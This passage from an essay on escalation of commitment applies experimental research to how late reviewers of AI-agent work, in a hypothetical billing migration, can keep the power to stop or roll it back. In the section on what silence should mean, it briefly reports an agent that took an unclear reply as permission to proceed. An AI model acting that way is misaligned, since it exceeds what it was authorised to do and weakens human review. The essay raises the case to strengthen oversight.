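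The largest dataset on successive changes covers code written mostly by people. *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems* (Belhouchette, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) studied 29,580 chains of changes, in which each change builds on the one before. In most projects, the median chain had two changes. The study reports how long reviews took at the beginning, middle and end of a chain, but not how often reviewers approved changes at each position.

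Review times show no steady decline in attention. Reviews of changes in the middle of a chain took longest, probably because each had to wait for the one before it. In one of the three groups of projects, the typical review took longer for the last change than for the first (324 hours versus 270). In the other two, it took slightly less time for the last change than for the first.

These chains also differ from a staged project because developers can submit the whole chain before reviewers have approved any of it. The changes must then merge in order. The earlier changes can still go ahead if a reviewer rejects the last one, but if a reviewer rejects the first, everything built on it has to move to a new base or wait. The reviewer of the first change therefore has the most work at stake, whereas in the billing migration the reviewer at handoff 8 does. A researcher looking for escalation in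 these chains should expect to find it at the beginning.

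## How a late checkpoint can keep the power to stop

A company has to decide how to run the review at handoff 8 without knowing how strongly accumulated work sways people who review agents. Researchers have tested several escalation remedies on executives, managers and students, but no published study appears to have tested one at an agent handoff. Whether a remedy works also depends on why reviewers are lenient. Changing the reviewer helps only if the old reviewer's history was the problem, whereas making a rollback easier helps even if every late approval so far has been correct.

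### A new reviewer or a rule set in advance

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) provides the most direct comparison of remedies. In controlled experiments, senior executives deciding whether to stop a failing new product were strongly biased towards keeping it. The researchers then tested five decision aids. Neither better information nor having executives write their own stopping rule at launch reduced the bias much. The two most effective aids were a ready-made stopping rule that executives committed to in advance and a new decision maker who took over when it was time to stop or continue. The new decision maker worked slightly better, but no aid removed the bias completely.

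Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that some people in those experiments ignored the rule they had written. People may find it easier to break a rule they wrote themselves. For the migration, this suggests that the company should fix its criteria early, and that someone other than the later reviewer should write them. Handoff 1 is a good time to do this, because the first agent has just listed everything the old system does and nobody has designed the data model yet. One criterion might be that the new system must handle every kind of customer on the list, including those who pay in two currencies.

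Biyalogorsky and colleagues also recommend basing stopping rules on objective data, which a reviewer can't get around by writing down a low probability. For the copying scripts, the criterion could be that credit balances match in both systems for a random sample of accounts. The sample has to be large enough to catch uncommon errors. If the scripts get 1% of accounts wrong, a sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including one of them, while a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance.

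A failed criterion should only prevent the reviewer from approving the work unchanged. It shouldn't automatically lead to a rollback, since a repair or a further check can be better when redoing the work would take a lot of effort.

The evidence for bringing in a new reviewer is weaker than *Pulling the Plug* suggests, because Dunegan and colleagues found support for the idea only under certain conditions. The replication that FORRT classes as mixed also tested changing who is responsible. A new reviewer also offers little protection against the completion effect.

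The old reviewer may sometimes be the better choice. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker*, presented a project's first decision as a real option, which treats the first investment as buying the chance to continue later, once a particular event has shown whether continuing is worthwhile. People who had assessed the project this way regarded bad news about that event as worse and more important. They escalated less, so keeping the same decision maker became an advantage. In the valve experiment, by contrast, participants played down whatever had gone badly.

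The engineer who reviews the migration at handoff 4 could therefore record which later result should stop it, such as a mismatch in the credit balances. This would help only with dangers somebody had thought of, so an engineer who had never wondered about currencies wouldn't list the one-currency data model as a reason to stop.

### Changing what the reviewer answers for

A company could also keep the same reviewer but change what they are accountable for. Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several techniques for reducing escalation. Holding people accountable for how they made a decision reduced escalation, while holding them accountable for how it turned out tended to increase it. Making a bad outcome less threatening also reduced escalation. These results fit the idea that people escalate to justify themselves.

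Two later experiments cast doubt on the accountability results. The first followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible, and the second used a stronger form of accountability and a larger sample, but neither found an effect. Dunegan and colleagues also found no support for a remedy related to the third technique, reducing the risk of failure.

Asking reviewers to explain their reasoning takes little effort. Biyalogorsky and colleagues suggest having decision makers write down how they might be wrong, but warn that this may not correct opinions formed without much analysis. The exercise forces decision makers to pay attention to bad news.

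Molden and Hui (2011), in *Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment*, object that outside oversight and divided responsibility take substantial resources and have adverse effects of their own. They tested a method that takes fewer resources, based on the decision maker's frame of mind. In Nickel and colleagues' summary of the results, people who focused on hopes and possible gains escalated less than people who focused on duties and avoiding losses. But Nickel and colleagues also list two experiments by Barsky and Zyphur (2016) in which people focused on gains escalated more when they were closer to completion. Encouraging a reviewer to think about possible gains might therefore reduce escalation at handoff 4 but increase it at handoff 8.

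### What silence should mean

Some reviewers will not respond, so the company has to decide in advance whether the agents then start stage 9 or wait. The best available evidence is about a slightly different question, whether people escalate more when they have to act to continue.

Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, adapted the aeroplane story. In their version, participants had started a $10 million project, had spent half the money and half the planned six years, and had just learned that a rival was selling a better design. Some read that the project would close unless they took action to authorise more money. Others read that it would continue unless they took action to stop it. Everyone rated their willingness to continue from 0 to 100.

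In all four experiments, people were more willing to continue when continuing counted as taking action, by 9 to 17 points. The combined effect was a d of 0.37, slightly smaller than the average sunk-cost effect on decisions to continue a project. Feldman and Wong argue that bad news makes people want to act, so they favour whichever option counts as action. They cite a study about two football coaches whose teams lost, one after changing the players and one after leaving them alone. Most people (78%) thought the coach who made changes would feel more regret, but only 31% did when both teams had also lost their previous match.

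The effect is probably real but may be a little smaller than 0.37. In the fourth experiment, participants gave a rating, imagined how they would feel about each outcome, and then gave a second rating. The combined figure uses the second rating, which showed a larger effect. Using the first rating would lower the combined figure to about 0.33. Feldman and Wong also used only one story, about a project at its halfway point, so the effect could differ near the end of a project.

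Taken alone, these results favour letting the migration continue unless the reviewer stops it, because stopping is then the active choice. But every participant gave an answer, and a busy reviewer might not. Suppose 100 migrations with a serious flaw reach handoff 8. Reviewers who respond reject 60% of them if work continues by default and 50% if it halts by default. If everyone responds, continuing by default catches ten more. If 20 reviewers don't respond, it catches only 48 (60% of 80), while halting by default catches 60 (50% of 80, plus the 20 that nobody authorised). Halting by default is better if more than about 9% of reviewers don't respond.

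The company could get most of both advantages by pausing the agents until the reviewer records a verdict. In Feldman and Wong's experiments, doing nothing determined whether the project continued, but here it only prolongs the pause, and a rollback takes as much action as an approval. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement, and it delays sound projects when reviewers are slow.

Whichever default the company chooses, it should tell its reviewers. When Feldman and Wong left the default unstated in their third experiment, 79 of 101 people assumed that the project would go ahead if they did nothing. Agents can make the same assumption. The agent in Abdo and Brom's book project took an unclear reply as permission to proceed. The pause should therefore be a technical control that agents can't override, not an instruction in their notes.

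### Scores that improve near the end

Cooper wants companies to judge projects at gates by visible criteria that measure whether each project is a good investment, not just whether the team has finished its tasks. Each manager at the gate scores the project on a short list of criteria. The scores then go up on a screen so the managers can discuss their differences. In one of his examples, a project passes with 65 points out of 100.

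A total score can hide a fatal flaw. Suppose the migration is scored on ten criteria worth ten points each. It gets 8 on nine of them and 0 on the data model, and passes comfortably with 72. The company would need to treat some criteria as conditions that a good score elsewhere can't offset.

Cooper also recommends tracking a project's economic health with the Productivity Index, which is the project's updated value divided by the money or person-days still needed to finish it. The index excludes past spending, so it seems well suited to a reviewer who wants to ignore sunk costs. In Cooper's example, Project Delta starts with an index of $16,700 per person-day, which should rise throughout a year of development. Around month 7, customers show little enthusiasm for the prototypes and some tasks overrun. The index dips, and the company schedules an immediate gate meeting.

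As Cooper notes, the forecast index rises quickly near the end because little work remains. This can make a mediocre project look excellent. Suppose a migration would be worth $110,000 when finished and each of its ten stages costs $10,000, so it barely repays its cost. During stage 5, a flaw cuts its value to $60,000.

| Point in the project | Cost to finish | Index without the flaw | Index with the flaw |
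|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Handoff 4 | 60 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Handoff 5 | 50 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Handoff 8 | 20 | 5.5 | 3.0 |

The index dips at handoff 5, where nobody reviews the work. By handoff 8 it has reached 3.0, well above its level at the previous review, although the project has lost almost half its value. The reviewer can see the problem only by comparing 3.0 with the 5.5 in the original forecast. A late reviewer therefore needs both the forecast and the actual index, which Cooper's chart of Project Delta shows together.

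Approval can also have the higher index when a rollback would be better. In the migration with the suspect copying scripts, a sound system is worth 150, a flawed one loses 50, and the correct threshold for rolling back at handoff 8 is a 30% chance of a flaw. If the chance is 35%, approving produces a system worth 80 on average at a further cost of 20, an index of 4.0. Rolling back produces a system worth 150 at a further cost of 80, an index of 1.9. Rolling back still leaves the company 10 better off, with a net value of 70 instead of 60. A reviewer who chose the higher index would approve until the chance of a flaw reached 56%.

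Dividing by the remaining cost makes sense when money or staff are scarce, because the 60 saved by avoiding a rollback could go to a better project. Cooper designed the index partly to rank projects that compete for the same people. Agents are seldom scarce, so a reviewer of agent work should usually subtract the remaining cost from the value instead of dividing the value by it.

Cooper's system of red flags may be more useful for agent work. A project leader has to report certain problems, such as a technical obstacle or a fall in expected profit, as soon as they appear, and managers can call an emergency meeting. If an engineer notices wrong credit balances during stage 6 and the review happens at handoff 6, four stages of rework would be at stake instead of six, and the approval threshold would be 20% instead of 30%. But false alarms interrupt sound work, and people may learn to ignore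 later ones.

### How companies have stopped projects

Sarangee, Woolley and colleagues (2014) interviewed 31 managers and engineers about 15 projects that high-technology companies had ended before completion. Their paper, *De‐escalation Mechanisms in High‐technology Product Innovation*, reports several methods that earlier research had not documented, including internal competitions, comprehensive product testing, continual reassessment of a project's assumptions, and dropping individual features instead of whole projects.

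All 15 projects ended, so the interviews can't show how often the same methods fail. The managers may also have credited a method with a decision that had other causes. Still, some of these methods would be easier with agents. The company could list "each customer pays in one currency" as an assumption and have an agent check it against real records at every handoff. It could also hold a competition by having two sets of agents design the data model from separately written instructions. If one design proved flawed, the reviewer could return to the other, though later stages would still need rework.

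How the company presents these alternatives may affect the verdict. Kwong and Wong (summarised in HKUST, 2017) ran four experiments with undergraduates. In one scenario, a company had spent $100 million on a phone battery when a competitor released a better one. Participants divided the remaining $100 million between the battery and a new phone screen. People escalated less when the alternative was split into several options, such as a brighter screen or a sharper one, than when it was presented as a single option. They escalated more when the failing project was split into parts.

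A review form that offers only "approve" and "reject" groups repair, rollback and ending the project under "reject", though they are quite different. Listing them separately should make reviewers less likely to approve flawed work. By the same logic, the form shouldn't offer five kinds of approval. But the longer list would also make reviewers less likely to approve sound work, so the form needs to show the downsides of each option.

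### A late review for the billing migration

The company could combine these remedies as follows. "Tested" means that researchers tried the step on people making decisions about products, not on reviewers of agent work. Nobody appears to have tested the whole combination.

| Step | Evidence | Main cost or risk | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer new to the project decides at handoff 8 | Tested, with mixed results | Time to learn the project, and missing context | The old reviewer's history causes leniency |
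| Someone else fixes the criteria at handoff 1 | Tested for ready-made stopping rules | The criteria may miss an unforeseen flaw | Reviewers lower their standards as work accumulates |
| The file omits past spending and percentage complete | Inferred from experiments that varied this information | The reviewer may work them out anyway | Spending or nearness to the end sways reviewers |
| The form lists repair, rollback and ending separately, with prices | Separate listing tested; prices inferred | The estimates may be wrong or biased | Reviewers overlook alternatives or misjudge their cost |
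| Agents wait until the reviewer records a verdict | Inferred | Delay | Some reviewers won't respond |
| The company saves a sound version at every handoff | Inferred from the arithmetic of rework | Record keeping | Rework is expensive enough to affect the decision |

The third step is to leave the progress bar and the total bill out of the file, since the reviewer needs neither. It follows from *Too Close to Quit*, which found that completion affected bank managers' willingness to invest. The step can only partly succeed, because a sensible reviewer has to know the future costs, and these roughly reveal how far the project has come. At handoff 8, for example, the form might say that finishing the current version costs $20,000 and that patching the copying scripts would add $4,000. Rolling back to the end of stage 2 and finishing from there would cost $80,000, and ending the project would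 cost nothing more. These prices show that a lot of work already exists.

Somebody independent of the project should estimate the losses used to set the threshold for stopping. A manager who wants to finish could overstate the rework a rollback would require, and even an unbiased reviewer would then approve too often. Overstating the rework by half would raise the apparent threshold from 30% to 45%.

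Of these steps, saving versions depends least on why reviewers are lenient. Besides the code, the company should save the tests, the instructions to the agents and the answers staff gave along the way. If these let agents redo stages 5 to 8 at half the original cost, the cost of rework falls from $60,000 to $40,000, and the threshold at handoff 8 falls from 30% to 20%. A flaw that was rightly judged too expensive to fix by rollback may then be worth fixing.

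The company should also add a review at handoff 9, so that somebody can act on what the rehearsal reveals.

This much review would be excessive for a small job. If agents can complete a migration for $500, two days of a newcomer's time cost more than the migration. The company could instead pay for a second version and have agents compare the results, though somebody must still examine any assumption both versions share.

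### Stopping good projects

One objection to stricter late reviews is that they will also stop good projects. Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, note that abandoning a successful course of action too early is also a serious error, but that most past research has focused on escalation. Nickel and colleagues add that errors of stopping too early are harder to measure.

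A reviewer who is too strict can cost the company as much as one who is too lenient. The 500 migrations with a suspected flaw in stage 3 fall into five equal groups, with probabilities of a flaw from 5% to 45%. At handoff 8, a lenient reviewer who approved all of them would cost the company $4 million more on average than one who applied the 30% threshold. A strict reviewer who rolled back every project with more than a 10% chance of a flaw would also cost it $4 million more. The lenient reviewer would let through all 125 real flaws and the strict one only 5, so the strict one is better if customers suffer harm that the company's figures leave out. If there is no such harm, replacing the lenient reviewer with the strict one brings no benefit.

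A late review should make rejection possible without making it routine. Accurate prices help the reviewer find the right threshold for rejection, and a $2,000 check of the credit balances can often replace a guess about whether to approve or reject the work. A mistaken rollback is also easier to reverse than a cancelled product. If the company keeps the rejected scripts and later finds that they were sound, it can restore them and lose only the time and money spent since the rollback.

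The newcomer's lack of context is harder to deal with, because anyone who explains the project may also pass on their optimism. One solution is to split the judgement. At handoff 4, the engineer records an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw and the reasons for it. At handoff 8, before seeing that estimate, the newcomer examines the trial run and judges only how much more likely the wrong balances would be if the scripts were flawed than if they were sound. The newcomer then uses Bayes' rule to combine the two judgements into a chance of a flaw, and compares it with the approval threshold. This uses the engineer's knowledge without letting the engineer reinterpret the bad news. The method still fails if the engineer was too optimistic at handoff 4, so the newcomer should read the reasons as well as the number.
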